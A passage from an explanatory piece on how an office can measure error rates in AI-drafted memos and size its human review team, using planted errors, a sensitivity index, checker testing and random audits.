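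Seeing a colleague's comments on a memo can influence a reviewer's judgment, just as hearing the dose before checking it can influence a nurse's. So the office should give each reviewer a clean copy and compare their comments afterwards.

An office should also choose reviewers who know different things. In the example office, one flawed draft in ten contains an error that a reviewer would never find. A second brake engineer would probably miss most of the same errors. A lawyer would miss different ones. If the lawyer's blind spots were unrelated to the engineer's and both had enough time, only one flawed draft in 100 would get past them. Two full reviews of every memo would take 66 reviewers. Giving only the 15 high-stakes memos two full reviews would raise the total from 11 reviewers to 20.

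### Measuring an office's own error rates

To use the formula, an office has to replace the invented inputs with its own figures. Before measuring anything, it should write down what counts as a serious error, so that the error rate doesn't depend on who is counting. One possible definition is an error that would change the recommendation or undermine the legal basis.

To estimate *p*₀, the office can take a random sample of AI drafts before review and have its best people check them against the original evidence, without a deadline. If they find serious errors in 30 of 100 drafts, the rate is about 30 percent, give or take 9 points. This is precise enough for planning, because the number of reviewers changes slowly with *p*₀. The example office needs 28 reviewers if the rate is 21 percent and 37 if it is 39 percent. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since even the best people miss some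 errors.

To estimate *κ*, the office can plant known errors in sound memos and record when reviewers find them. If they find *a* errors in the first *r* hours and *b* in the next *r* hours, then

*κ* = (1 / *r*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

Suppose the office plants 100 errors, and reviewers find 41 in the first two hours and 22 in the next two. This gives a *κ* of about 0.31, but the estimate is sensitive to chance. If they had found 17 errors in the second two hours, *κ* would be 0.44, and if they had found 27, it would be 0.21. The office should therefore combine several months of tests before using the results to decide whether to hire or dismiss anyone. It should also estimate *κ* separately for each kind of error.

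The test should also include sound memos, to show how many of them reviewers wrongly reject. Gan and Gan combine that rate with the share of errors caught in a standard measure called the sensitivity index:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound memos rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors but rejects 30 percent of sound memos scores 1.05. A colleague who catches 50 percent of errors but rejects only 5 percent of sound memos scores 1.64, and is better at telling good work from bad. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases estimates the score with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 sound cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rare false alarms.

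An office that uses an AI checker should test its reviewers with and without the checker, and also test the checker alone. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared score of reviewers using the checker is the sum of their squared score without it and the checker's own squared score. If those are 2.71 and 6.25, reviewers using the checker should reach a squared score of 8.96. If they fall short, they may be deferring to the checker when it is wrong, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence.

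An office can also use planted errors to keep a running estimate of its escape rate. Suppose that in one month reviewers catch 80 percent of the planted errors and find real errors in 48 of 240 drafts. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, 60 drafts contained real errors (48 / 0.8). Reviewers therefore missed the errors in 12 drafts, an escape rate of 5 percent (12 / 240). The true rate is likely higher, because real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones, which are limited to mistakes someone thought of.

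The office can check that estimate by auditing a random sample of the memos it has released. States already do this for food benefits. According to Chohlas-Wood, they draw a random sample of households every month, and auditors review the case files, re-interview the recipients and collect new information, which can reveal unreported income. An auditor of the tank-car memo would go back to the accident reports and call a few inspectors.

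One 20-hour audit a week would take more than one reviewer's bookable time and produce 52 results a year. Even if all 52 were clean, the office could not be 95 percent confident that its escape rate was below 5 percent, which takes 59 clean audits in a row (0.95^59 is about 0.048). Several small offices could share an audit team, which would also have less reason to overlook the reviewers' mistakes than the reviewers themselves. If the audits showed an escape rate of 10 percent when the office had planned for 5, it would have to lower its cap on drafts until it had more reviewers or better ones.
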